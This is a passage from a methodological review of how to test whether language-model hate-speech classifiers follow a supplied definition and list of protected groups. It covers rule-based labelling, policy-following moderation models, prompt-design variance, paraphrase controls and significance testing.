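The researcher then repeats the removal for sex, religion and so on. Each group in the texts should fall under only one item in the list. HateCheck's own list is a poor starting point because, after the researcher removes "sex", a model could still reasonably treat women as protected under "gender identity" or, in some sentences, "pregnancy".

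The main result for each group is its listing effect, which is the percentage of hostile sentences about the group that the model flags when the group is listed, minus the percentage it flags when the group is left out. With a closed list, the effect is 100 points for a model that follows the list perfectly and zero for one that ignores it. In Willats and colleagues' experiment, the effect for Trump voters was at least 90 points (94% minus at most 4%).

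Spillover is the result of the same subtraction for a group whose status has not changed, and it should be zero. Removing homeless people from the list had a spillover of 9 points on Trump voters. Unlike excess error, neither figure for a group changes just because the model has become worse at labelling another group.

The listing effect compares the labels from a prompt that lists a group with those from a prompt that leaves it out. Adding the group and removing it give the same comparison in reverse, so the effect can't be used to tell whether models are less likely to follow an inclusion than an omission. Researchers also need the labels the model gives without a definition. They can then test inclusion by taking the hostile sentences the model misses without a definition and counting how many it flags when the group is listed. They can test omission by taking the hostile sentences it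 flags without a definition and counting how many it stops flagging when the group is left out.

A test of the group list should include groups that differ in how firmly the model's default concept of hate speech covers them, and the researcher has to check this for each model. In the study by Willats and colleagues, for example, OpenAI's moderation service labelled 99% of the sentences about homeless people correctly without being given a list that named them. The test also needs harmless sentences about every group, because adding a group to the list might lead a model to flag any mention of it.

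Reordering the list in a prompt often changes the labels, though it shouldn't. When Li and colleagues shuffled their lists of rules, Qwen3-4B's verdicts were consistent only about 80% of the time, and DynaGuard's accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Placing the tested characteristic first, in the middle and last would show whether its position matters. If removing the characteristic changes no more labels than moving it does, the test hasn't shown that removing it has an effect.

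Paraphrasing the definition provides a similar control. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, call the share of labels that change after a paraphrase the paraphrase floor. In their test of three recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, switching to a competing definition always changed more labels, on average, than paraphrasing the original. Of the six concepts tested, hate speech was the least sensitive to the choice of definition, with as few as 2.9% of labels changing. Their 600 texts were a random sample of comments, many of which were probably harmless under any definition. Testing the list of protected groups requires enough hostile sentences about the group being added or removed, which HateCheck's 325 shared templates would supply.

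A list with an open ending needs the most preparation, because the researcher must first decide which unlisted groups the ending covers. Legal lists with a general clause do not protect every group. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls such lists "semi-closed", because the grounds they name can limit which others a court may add. For example, the words "other status" in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights do not cover every difference between people. A researcher might decide that immigration status is similar to the listed characteristics and that being an artist is not. A model that takes account of the ending should then flag more of the hostile sentences about immigrants with the open list than with the closed one, but should not flag more of the hostile sentences about artists.

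## Ways to make the classifier follow the group list

Hy4 changed its label for only 4% of the hostile sentences about immigrants when the prompt contained a definition that does not list immigration status. To make the labels follow the list more closely, a researcher can keep the list out of the prompt, ask the model only to describe the attack, and then apply the list with a fixed rule. The researcher can also use a model trained to apply whatever policy the prompt contains.

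### Applying the list by rule

In the first method, the model answers questions about the text: whom it attacks, because of which attribute, in what way, and whether the writer endorses the attack. The prompt contains no definition of hate speech and never asks for the final label. The model picks most of its answers from fixed menus. The menu of attributes should be longer than any list the researcher plans to use, so it needs occupation and political views as well as religion. A few lines of code then compare the answers with the list, as in this invented example:

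```
Text         Nobody should rent a flat to immigrants.

Model's answers
  Target       immigrants
  Attribute    immigration status
  Attack       call for discrimination
  Endorsed     yes

Rule         Hateful if the writer endorses an attack
             and the attribute is on the list.

List A       race, religion, sex, immigration status   ->  hateful
List B       race, religion, sex                       ->  non-hateful
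```

The model answers once and neither list is in its prompt, so any change in the label comes from the list the rule uses. Bunovska's relabelling is similar, but takes its tags from an existing test suite. The menu also fixes in advance whether immigrants count under national origin, which HateCheck's definition left Hy4 to decide.

The listing effect now depends on how accurately the model detects attacks and identifies the attributes they target. Suppose it detects 95% of the attacks on immigrants and gives immigration status as the only attribute in 90% of those. Removing immigration status from the list then changes the labels of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the attacks on immigrants. It can change the labels of attacks on other groups only where the model named the wrong attribute.

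An early version of this method appeared in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022). That system first finds the parts of a post, such as the target and the protected characteristic, and then derives the label from them, so the parts are the basis for the label rather than a justification added afterwards. One of the paper's examples is "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty". It names a group and contains an insult, but the writer rejects the insult, so the rule must account for whether the writer endorses the attack.

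### Splitting the question

Asking several questions does not by itself make a classifier more accurate. Paschalides and colleagues compared a direct question about hate speech with separate questions whose answers were combined by a fixed rule. For three of their datasets, a text counted as hateful if it targeted people for a covered identity and was abusive. The Dynamic dataset needed a longer rule, with questions about intent and the type of conduct. The table shows macro-F1 for the direct question, then for the separate questions.

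| Model | HateCheck | Dynamic | HateXplain | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 / 0.978 | 0.897 / 0.895 | 0.776 / 0.720 | 0.682 / 0.683 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 / 0.950 | 0.858 / 0.851 | 0.677 / 0.622 | 0.691 / 0.627 |
| CoPE | 0.936 / 0.940 | 0.826 / 0.824 | 0.641 / 0.637 | 0.676 / 0.667 |

Across all the models tested, splitting the task into separate questions significantly improved the score in 20% of the comparisons and lowered it in about 37%. One reason for the lower scores may be that errors add up. If a model answers each of two questions correctly for 95% of hateful texts, and its errors are independent, a rule that needs both answers to be right finds only about 90% of those texts.

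These results do not show whether a rule makes the labels follow a group list, because Paschalides and colleagues did not change the list. The question about targeting also still referred to the dataset's definition, so the model had to apply the list itself.

### xList-Hate

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision into ten yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the text targets anyone because of a protected characteristic, with examples from race to age followed by "etc." The second is whether the text is derogatory. The next six cover slurs or stereotypes, dehumanisation, scapegoating, calls for exclusion, threats, and incitement to violence. The last two are whether the speaker endorses the message and whether a member of the group would feel attacked.

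The model answers each question in a separate call, so one answer cannot influence another. A decision tree, a small flow chart learned from labelled data, turns the ten answers into a label. Girón and colleagues chose a learned tree over a fixed rule because each dataset reflects a different unstated idea of hate speech. The method is not zero-shot, because the tree needs labelled data and the prompts contain worked examples.

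The tests covered eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and measured the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random non-hateful one (0.5 is guessing). Each tree was trained on one dataset and tested on others. The checklist beat direct prompting in 37 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. With Gemma 3 27B, for example, the AUC on HateXplain rose from 0.605 to 0.802. Part of this gain may come from the worked examples and labelled data, which the direct prompt lacked.

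Fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on the labelled texts, is a harder comparison. The table shows the AUC for Mistral Small 24B. Stormfront is a dataset of posts from a white supremacist forum.

| Training dataset | Same dataset: checklist | Same dataset: fine-tuned | Other datasets: checklist | Other datasets: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHS | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.658 |
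| Stormfront | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.809 |

This model's results make the checklist look better than it does overall. Across all eight models and three training datasets, the checklist had a higher average AUC than fine-tuning on other datasets in only 8 of 24 cases. The paper's claim that the checklist transfers better rests mainly on relative AUC, which divides the score on a new dataset by the score on the training dataset, so a method that does poorly on its training dataset can look good on this measure. After training on MHS, the smallest Llama model had a relative AUC of 108% with the checklist and 99% with fine-tuning, although fine-tuning had a much higher AUC on the other datasets (0.851 versus 0.684).

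A more serious drawback for a researcher with a group list is that the learned tree makes little use of the first question, about a protected target. Girón and colleagues found that the answers about dehumanisation, threats and slurs had the most influence, and the answer to the first question had very little. None of the five decision paths they print includes that question. They suggest that it is redundant because dehumanising language presupposes a target. But the questions about dehumanisation and threats refer only to "some group", which need not be protected. One of their worked examples is a call to kill the "traitors" who voted for a policy. The answer to the first question is no, because political affiliation is not protected, but the text is plainly a threat. A tree that skips the first question could label the text hateful, and editing the group list would not change that label.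 A fixed rule that requires a listed attribute avoids this problem.

### Errors about the target and the attribute

The rule can only be as accurate as the model's answers. In *From Triage to Impact*, Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models identify the target and the attribute in Persian posts from X and Instagram. Their benchmark has 1,200 texts, a quarter of them harmless. For each harmful text, the models chose from 12 target groups and 14 attributes, and could give more than one answer. Micro-F1 pools the answers for all categories, so common categories count for more than they do in macro-F1. Both scores are out of 100.

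| Model | Target group, micro-F1 | Attribute, micro-F1 | Attribute, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 71.1 | 73.4 | 59.7 |
| o3 | 68.1 | 65.9 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.0 | 64.1 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.1 | 63.5 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 43.0 | 48.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 42.7 | 45.0 | 28.2 |

The results also varied by target. Five of the models found more than 80% of the attacks on migrants and ethnic or religious minorities, but none found more than 61% of those on activists, journalists and academics.

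Some of these errors are debatable. The reference labels come from another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a sample of 100 texts, two human annotators agreed on the attribute with a micro-F1 of only 66.3, below Grok's agreement with Gemini. Some categories also overlap, such as "group membership" and "political affiliation". An insult to clerics could concern their religion, occupation or politics.

Only some errors in identifying the target change the final label. If religion and ethnicity are both on the list, confusing them makes no difference. If religion is listed and occupation is not, the label for the insult to clerics depends on which of the two the model chooses. A more useful score would measure how often the model correctly decides whether the target is on the list, but Kalhor and colleagues do not report this.

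### Checking explanations against the list

Researchers can also use the group list to check labels a model has already given. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores the explanation a model writes for its label. One of its four components searches the explanation for a group on a chosen list. The default is the United Nations' list of targets of hate, but users can choose lists from Meta, YouTube or Twitter, or supply their own. If the model calls a text hateful, the explanation must also connect the group to the hateful content.

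The other three components check whether the explanation states a conclusion, whether masking the words it quotes changes the model's estimate of whether the text is hateful, and whether the label fits these findings. The overall score is the average of the four components. On HateCheck, Mistral-7B and Gemma-27B had almost the same accuracy (85%), but Mistral scored 0.55 and Gemma scored 0.73, mostly because masking the words that Mistral quoted had little effect on its estimate.

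Three annotators judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. They agreed with the automatic check about as well as with one another on whether an explanation identified the right group (a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, of about 0.74). The printed formulas need checking before anyone reuses them. Under them, a non-hateful label counts as consistent only if the explanation names no listed group, so a correct explanation of counter-speech about Muslims would count as inconsistent. GPT-4o's reported averages on a Korean dataset, 0.997 for naming a group and 0.980 for consistency, cannot both follow from these formulas, since half the texts are non-hateful and the model's accuracy was 74%.

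If a researcher applied the check with their own list, it would flag a "hateful" label when the explanation names only furries and the list does not include them. The check does not correct the label, and an explanation that names a listed group does not prove that the list affected the decision.

### Models trained to apply a supplied policy

Most ready-made moderation models have fixed categories. Chakrabarti and colleagues compared eleven and found that only three were designed to take a written policy as input: STAND-Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Their own model, CoPE, also takes a written policy and was trained on contradictory policies for the same text. They report that it equals or beats much larger models in seven areas of harm. In the more recent tests by Paschalides and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol scored higher than CoPE on all four datasets.

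OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies a policy when using the model, and the model reasons about how to apply it (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard …* (2025), OpenAI reports a test in which the models received several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the labels under all of them were right. The larger model achieved 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking. The training evidently helped, but the larger model still got at least one label wrong on more than half of the texts.

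In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a policy when it changes. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten areas including discrimination. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn permitted content into a violation. The third expresses similar rules in invented terms, so that a model cannot rely on familiar ideas of harm. The correct set of violated rules therefore changes while the conversation stays the same. The table shows how often each model found exactly the right set when it read the whole policy and when it judged one rule at a time.

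| Model | Input | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Exact agreement is a strict measure, because one error among 16 rules makes the whole answer wrong. Even so, exceptions reduced gpt-oss-safeguard's score to nearly zero when it read the whole policy. Hate speech policies also contain exceptions, such as Meta's weaker protection for immigrants. Judging one rule at a time raised the score to 42.3%, although Zhang and colleagues had already worked out which parts of the policy belonged together. A researcher could apply this to a group list by asking about each characteristic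 separately and combining the answers with a fixed rule.

Another approach is to train the model on one fixed policy. Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on examples labelled under their strict policy, which removes anything offensive. The model then reversed 21% of its earlier decisions to allow a post, compared with 48% when the policy was only in the prompt. They interpret the lower rate as stronger resistance to the policy, but the fine-tuned model seems to have roughly followed it. Of the 127 posts the model had earlier allowed, 99 seem to be ones that annotators had labelled neither hateful nor offensive, so the strict policy would allow them too. The fine-tuned model removed 5% of those and at least 75% of the rest.

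### Choosing between the methods

| | List applied by rule | Model trained to apply a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per text | One call, or one for each question | One call, sometimes with long reasoning |
| Trying another list | Rerun the rule on the stored answers | Label every text again |
| What a reader can check | Every answer, and the rule | The policy, and any reasoning the model gives |
| Main weakness | A wrong attribute can give a wrong label | The model may misapply the list |

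The rule is the better choice for comparing many lists, because the model doesn't have to read the texts again for each list. It can be slow if every question needs its own call. Mistral Small took about 1.2 seconds per text to answer the ten xList-Hate questions on one graphics card, whereas CoPE labels a text in under 0.2 seconds on a more powerful one. For a single list and a large stream of posts, a policy-trained model may be more practical. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and costly to run on all of a platform's content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate. It also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may misstate the policy.

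Unclear targets are difficult for both methods. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports two models' verdicts on a post that says of a state, "Kill it with fire!" Gemma 4 classified it as political commentary about a government and allowed it. Qwen 3.5 flagged it as an attack based on national and religious identity. If the list includes nationality, a rule would turn this disagreement about the target into opposite labels. The menu should therefore include "unclear". The researcher can then count the unclear texts first as hateful and then as non-hateful to see how much they affect the result.

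A text with several targets needs a separate set of answers for each. A rule that checks only whether a text mentions a protected group and contains abuse would label "My Muslim neighbours are lovely, but landlords are parasites" as hateful. Paschalides and colleagues avoided this error on HateCheck by requiring the targeting and the abuse to concern the same target. HateXScore is less strict, because an explanation passes if it names any one of the attacked groups.

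Coded language is a particular problem for the rule. If the model does not recognise that a code word refers to an ethnic group, it cannot name the attribute, and the text is labelled non-hateful under every list. A direct classifier might still label the text hateful because of its hostile tone. Goldzycher and Schneider's system probably had this problem with slurs once it required a recognisable group. Girón and colleagues found that the question about slurs had more influence on the label in larger models, possibly because those models recognise more of the rare terms. A glossary of code words in the prompt could help smaller models, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

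## Separating the definition's effect from other prompt effects

If a researcher deletes immigration status from a group list and 5% of the labels change, the deletion may have caused nearly all of those changes or hardly any. Labels also change when someone rewords the same definition, asks the questions in a different order or reruns the same prompt. To find out how much the deletion contributed, the researcher has to measure how many labels change for these other reasons on the same texts.

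### Which changes should alter the labels

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), sets out four criteria for judging a language model used in research. Validity means that the model performs the intended task and not a similar one. Performance is how well it does so on a chosen measure, such as agreement with human labels. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the same process is repeated. Sensitivity is how much the results change when the researcher slightly varies the prompt, the data or the model.

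AAPOR treats validity as a precondition because a good score on the wrong task is hard to interpret. A classifier that always applies its default concept of hate speech may be reliable and agree well with human annotators even though the definition in the prompt has no effect on its labels.

Low sensitivity is usually a good sign. In a test of definitions, it is good only for changes that leave the meaning alone.

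| Change to the prompt | Should the labels change? | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | No | Reliability |
| The definition in other words | No | Sensitivity |
| Question order, batching or output format | No | Sensitivity |
| A group added to a closed list or removed from it | Yes, for hostile texts about that group | Validity |

Some format changes also change the task. If the prompt offers "offensive" as a third label, the model can use it for borderline abuse, and may label fewer texts as hate speech for that reason alone.

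### Twelve task designs with one definition

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) kept the definition fixed and varied the task design. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. The tweets came from Davidson and colleagues' dataset.

The 12 designs combined three choices. The prompt asked about offensive language and then hate speech, about hate speech and then offensive language, or about each in a separate call. It contained one tweet or a batch of six, and it asked for labels alone or for labels with a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Each model ran each design three times at a temperature of 1, which produced 756,000 hate-speech labels, all but one of them usable.

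Repeated runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. Between different designs, with the same model and tweets, the median Cohen's kappa was 0.76. Reiter and colleagues compared designs using each tweet's most common label over the three runs, so run-to-run noise explains little of the drop. Agreement with the majority of human annotators was even lower, at 0.54.

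The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. The average across designs was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

Batching raised the hate-speech estimate by 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 9 for Mistral Large 3 but lowered it by 4 for Llama 3.1 70B, so no single correction would remove these differences. Part of this effect may have come from the examples in the prompts, which also mean the test was not strictly zero-shot. In the paper's sample prompts, the single-tweet version includes an example answer of "offensive, not hate speech", and the batched version adds a second example labeled "hate speech".

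More capable models seem to give steadier answers. GPT-5.4 changed its hate-speech label between designs for 15% of the tweets, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found a similar pattern when nine models rated 70 comments on ten questions, first in the original order and then in reverse. Most of the models gave less hateful ratings in the reverse order, but the shift was significant only for the four that ranked lowest on an index of general ability. For GPT-OSS 120B, which changed most, the odds of moving up to the next more hateful answer fell by 46%.

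A strong model still needs testing. Batching raised GPT-5.4's estimate of the share of hate speech in the same tweets by 3.6 percentage points from 17%, a relative increase of about a fifth.

### Dividing the variance between its sources

To see which choices mattered most, Reiter and colleagues calculated a prevalence estimate for every model *m*, task design *d* and run *r*, and fitted this model:

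estimate<sub>mdr</sub> = μ + η<sub>m</sub> + δ<sub>d</sub> + ζ<sub>md</sub> + ε<sub>mdr</sub>

Here μ is the overall average, η is the model's departure from it, and δ is the average effect of the task design. ζ is the design's additional effect on that particular model, and ε is what differs between runs. The terms are assumed to be independent, so their variances add up. Reiter and colleagues count both δ and ζ as task-design variance, because anyone who picks a design gets both effects.

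They then divided the total variance by the ordinary sampling variance, *p*(1 − *p*)/3,000, which reflects only the limited number of tweets. This ratio is called the design effect. The table adds one source of variance at a time for hate speech, with standard deviations and margins in percentage points.

| Source added | Its standard deviation | Cumulative standard deviation | 95% margin | Design effect |
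|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.86 | 0.86 | ±1.7 | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.38 | 0.94 | ±1.8 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.72 | 5.79 | ±11.4 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 6.93 | 9.03 | ±17.7 | 110.6 |

Sampling error alone gives a margin of about 2 points, but including uncertainty from the choice of model and design widens it to about 18 points.

The design effect of 110.6 includes the choice among seven models, so 45.5 is more relevant to someone who has already chosen a model. Both figures also depend on the number of texts, because adding texts shrinks the sampling variance but mostly leaves the other variances unchanged. With the same spread between models and designs, the 110.6 would fall to about 12 with 300 tweets and rise to over 1,000 with 30,000. The standard deviations in points are easier to apply to another study, although the very unstable Llama 3.1 8B presumably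 inflates them.

Comparing two definitions is less risky than estimating prevalence, because both prompts can use the same model and task design, and any effect common to both cancels out. This does not hold if a definition's effect depends on the task design. For example, the group list might influence the labels less when the model is given six tweets at once than when it is given one. Repeating the comparison in a second task design would reveal such a difference.

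Human labels also depend on the task design. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the labelling task. The standard deviation of the hate-speech estimate between versions was 2.7 points for people, and 5.1 for the models across the six designs that did not ask for confidence. The human versions differed from those six designs, so "almost twice as sensitive" is a rough comparison. Reiter and colleagues also compare a human design effect of 13 to 15 with the models' 110.6, but this is less fair because the models' figure includes the effect of model choice.

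Testing a prompt on people does not show how a model will respond to it. Asking about both concepts together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the share that models labeled offensive by 2.7 points.

### Stated confidence

A simpler approach would be to ask the model how sure it is and distrust the labels with low confidence. Reiter and colleagues tested this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of labels that agree with a comparison label. For hate speech, the gap was 0.06 when the comparison was the same model's label in another task design, 0.10 when it was the model's label in another run of the same design, and 0.16 when it was an individual human annotator's label. Confidence was therefore a better guide to the model's other labels than to human labels.

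Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores cannot replace a comparison of task designs, but their results show that low confidence from a good model can help find tweets whose labels change between designs. Given one tweet whose label changed and one whose label did not, GPT-5.4 gave the changed one lower confidence about 93% of the time (an AUC of 0.93). For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was only 0.68.

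A confidence score cannot show which way a tweet's label would change, and a prevalence estimate depends on that direction. Requesting a score also changes the labels. It lowered the hate-speech estimate by 1 point on average and by 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores also depend on the task design, as confidence in the offensive-language labels fell by 6.6 points when the same tweets were presented in batches of six.

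### Running the same prompt again

A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical labels. In a Delft bachelor thesis, *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, Santos (2026) found that Llama-3-8B repeated only 98.2% of its HateCheck labels with random sampling off. Processing the texts in batches of 32 removed the problem. When Mamaev and colleagues moved two open models to different hardware, about 1% of the labels changed, and some definition effects are hardly larger than that.

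Santos mainly tested whether a definition makes repeated labels more consistent. Both definitions tested made them slightly less consistent. Llama-3-8B labelled HateCheck without a definition, with the Bulgarian law and with Reddit's rule. Santos ran each prompt once per text, recorded the probability of each label, and drew 50 labels at random from those probabilities. Two labels drawn for the same text agreed 95.8% of the time without a definition, 95.2% with Reddit's rule and 93.4% with the Bulgarian law.

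Santos calls this a worsening, but it could also mean the model was partly following the definition. If a model labels a text hateful with probability *p*, two draws agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Suppose *p* is 0.98 for a hostile sentence about women when the prompt has no definition. The Bulgarian law does not cover women, so adding it should bring *p* close to zero. If *p* falls only to 0.60, agreement drops from 96% to 52%, even though the labels now fit the definition better. Santos suggests a similar explanation, that the Bulgarian law conflicts more with the concept of hate speech the model already has.

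The drawn labels also reflect only the probabilities from one pass and one wording of each definition, so the thesis cannot show how labels would change across real reruns or paraphrases. Melis and colleagues reran their prompts and found high consistency overall, though the effect of the definition evidently varied. Definitions that contained exceptions generally gave less consistent labels than the others, while adding HateCheck's definition made Flan-T5 more consistent.

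### How much a paraphrase changes

The table covers the 600 comments in the hate-speech test by Mamaev and colleagues. It shows the average share of labels that differed between two competing definitions and between two wordings of the same definition. The last column gives the lowest and highest shares of comments labelled hateful across the four definitions.

| Model | Competing definitions | Paraphrases | Hateful comments |
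|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% to 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0.7% to 3.3% |

On average, a different definition changed about twice as many labels as a paraphrase did, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for every model. But Claude's labels under the definitions by Davidson and colleagues and by Founta and colleagues differed for only 1.5% of the comments, compared with 1.4% after a paraphrase, so this comparison gives no evidence that Claude distinguished the two definitions.

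The choice of definition matters even though the percentages are low. Few comments were hateful, and Claude found about 4 with the narrowest definition and 20 with the widest. A study that counted hate speech would therefore report about five times as much with the widest definition as with the narrowest.

Some of the label changes seen after paraphrasing a prompt can be ordinary run-to-run variation. When Mamaev and colleagues reran some of their prompts on Claude about news reports of assassinations, 12.2% of the labels changed, about the same as the 12.1% that changed after paraphrasing, so the new wording may have had no effect. They did not rerun the hate-speech prompts.

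In other labelling tasks, the effect of paraphrasing a prompt depends on the kind of paraphrase. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms moved the results by about 3 points, which was not significant, while restructuring the clauses moved them by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings. A control that only swaps synonyms may therefore underestimate the effect of rewording, so that too much of the change in labels is attributed to the definition's content.

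Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting questions by the kind of answer they require. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across these prompts. The best prompt was a formal instruction to "examine the meaning of the question", and the worst began with a conversational "If someone asks the following question", but neither added information about the categories.

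It is also hard to be sure that two wordings mean the same thing. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked three annotators to rate whether pairs of paraphrased prompts set the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for differences in meaning. A language model's similarity score did not help, since it barely correlated with how well the resulting judgements agreed. A stricter check for a definition of hate speech is to have two people apply both wordings to a set of borderline texts and discard the paraphrase if it would change a correct label. A paraphrase that replaced "abuse" with "criticism", for example, would fail this check.

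### A design with paraphrases and a length control

A comparison with the no-definition prompt has another weakness, because the definition also makes the prompt longer. Studies of other prompt effects deal with this by inserting neutral text of the same length. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a placeholder reminder that asks only for a clear, properly formatted answer. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), the researchers matched the number of words exactly. Here is an invented pair for hate speech, with 31 words in each:

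```
Definition   Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at
             a person for belonging to one. Protected groups are
             those defined by race, religion, sex, sexual
             orientation, disability or age.
```

Control      The text below comes from a collection of short
             messages. Some messages contain spelling mistakes,
             links or unusual punctuation. Read the whole text once
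             before answering and ignore differences in layout.
```

If filler text of the same length changes as many labels as the definition does, the effect may have little to do with what the definition says about hate speech. The filler needs several wordings, as the definition does, because any one filler text could have its own effect. When two definitions differ by only one protected group, they are almost the same length, so testing paraphrases matters more than controlling for length.

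A full test would use two or more definitions and the length control, each in about five wordings, plus one prompt without a definition. The model would label the same texts with each prompt at least three times in each of at least two task designs. With two definitions and five wordings, this makes 16 prompts and at least 96 passes through the texts. A pilot on a few hundred texts can show where to save. For example, if repeated runs hardly differ, the money is better spent on more wordings.

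We can then separate differences between definitions from differences between paraphrases of the same definition. The table gives invented prevalence estimates, averaged over the runs, for three definitions with four wordings each.

| Definition | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 30% | 34% | 31% | 32% |
| B | 27% | 30% | 26% | 29% | 28% |
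| C | 25% | 22% | 23% | 26% | 24% |

Within each definition, the estimates have a variance of 3.33 (in squared percentage points), or a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The variance of the three definitions' means is 16. Differences in wording contribute 3.33/4 = 0.83 of that, because each mean averages four wordings. Subtracting this leaves a variance of 15.17 for the definitions, or a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The definitions therefore account for 15.17/(15.17 + 3.33) = 82% of the variance. The other 18% comes from the wordings and any run-to-run noise that averaging did not remove.

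With only one wording per definition, the researcher might have compared wording 2 of definition A with wording 2 of definition B and found no difference. If the definitions differ only in their lists, it is better to use the same wordings for every definition and take the difference within each wording. Four wordings then give four estimates of the list's effect.

More texts would not solve the problem of a single wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of an average result. Leaving out the terms for model, temperature and repeated runs, it is

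variance = σ²<sub>text</sub>/N + σ²<sub>wording</sub>/V + σ²<sub>text × wording</sub>/(N × V)

for N texts and V wordings. Only the terms with N in the denominator shrink as texts are added. In the invented example, an estimate from one wording has a margin of at least ±3.6 points even with a million texts, and averaging over four wordings halves it.

The formula requires that all the wordings measure the same concept. Competing definitions measure different concepts, so the researcher should average over the paraphrases of definition A but never over definitions A, B and C together.

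Wording is not always a major source of error. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, although differences in how it affected the judging models accounted for a further 12%.

### Testing the changed labels

Suppose a new definition changes 100 of 3,000 texts from hateful to non-hateful and 60 from non-hateful to hateful. The prevalence estimate falls by 40/3,000, or 1.3 percentage points, but the flip rate is 160/3,000, or 5.3%.

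McNemar's test shows whether the changes lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 2,840 texts whose labels stayed the same. If the definition had no overall direction, each of the 160 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

(100 − 60)² / (100 + 60) = 1,600/160 = 10

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.002. The 95% interval for the fall is about 0.5 to 2.2 points.

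Every prompt should label the same texts, because pairing the labels removes the variation between texts. If the first prompt labeled 30% of the texts hateful, a test that treated the two sets of labels as if they came from different texts would give a standard error of the difference of 1.2 points instead of 0.4, and a fall of 1.3 points would not be significant.

McNemar's test cannot replace the flip rate, because its statistic would be zero if the same 160 labels had changed with 80 in each direction. A significant result also doesn't show that the meaning of the definition caused the shift. A paraphrase that moved 70 labels one way and 40 the other would have a statistic of 8.2 and a *p*-value of 0.004. The researcher should run the same calculation on each paraphrase to see whether the definition causes a clearly larger shift than the paraphrases do.

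Suppose the paraphrases change 3% of the labels on average. The 5.3% changed by the definition is then 2.3 points higher. This gap is a useful summary, but it does not mean the definition's meaning changed exactly 2.3% of the labels, because both the meaning and the wording may affect a borderline text's label.

### Resampling whole templates

McNemar's test also assumes that the texts are independent. HateCheck's 325 shared hateful templates produce 2,275 sentences, seven from each template, and a prompt that changes the label of one sentence will often change the labels of the other six. If the 160 changed labels in the example came from as few as 23 templates, they would be much weaker evidence than 160 changed labels from unrelated posts.

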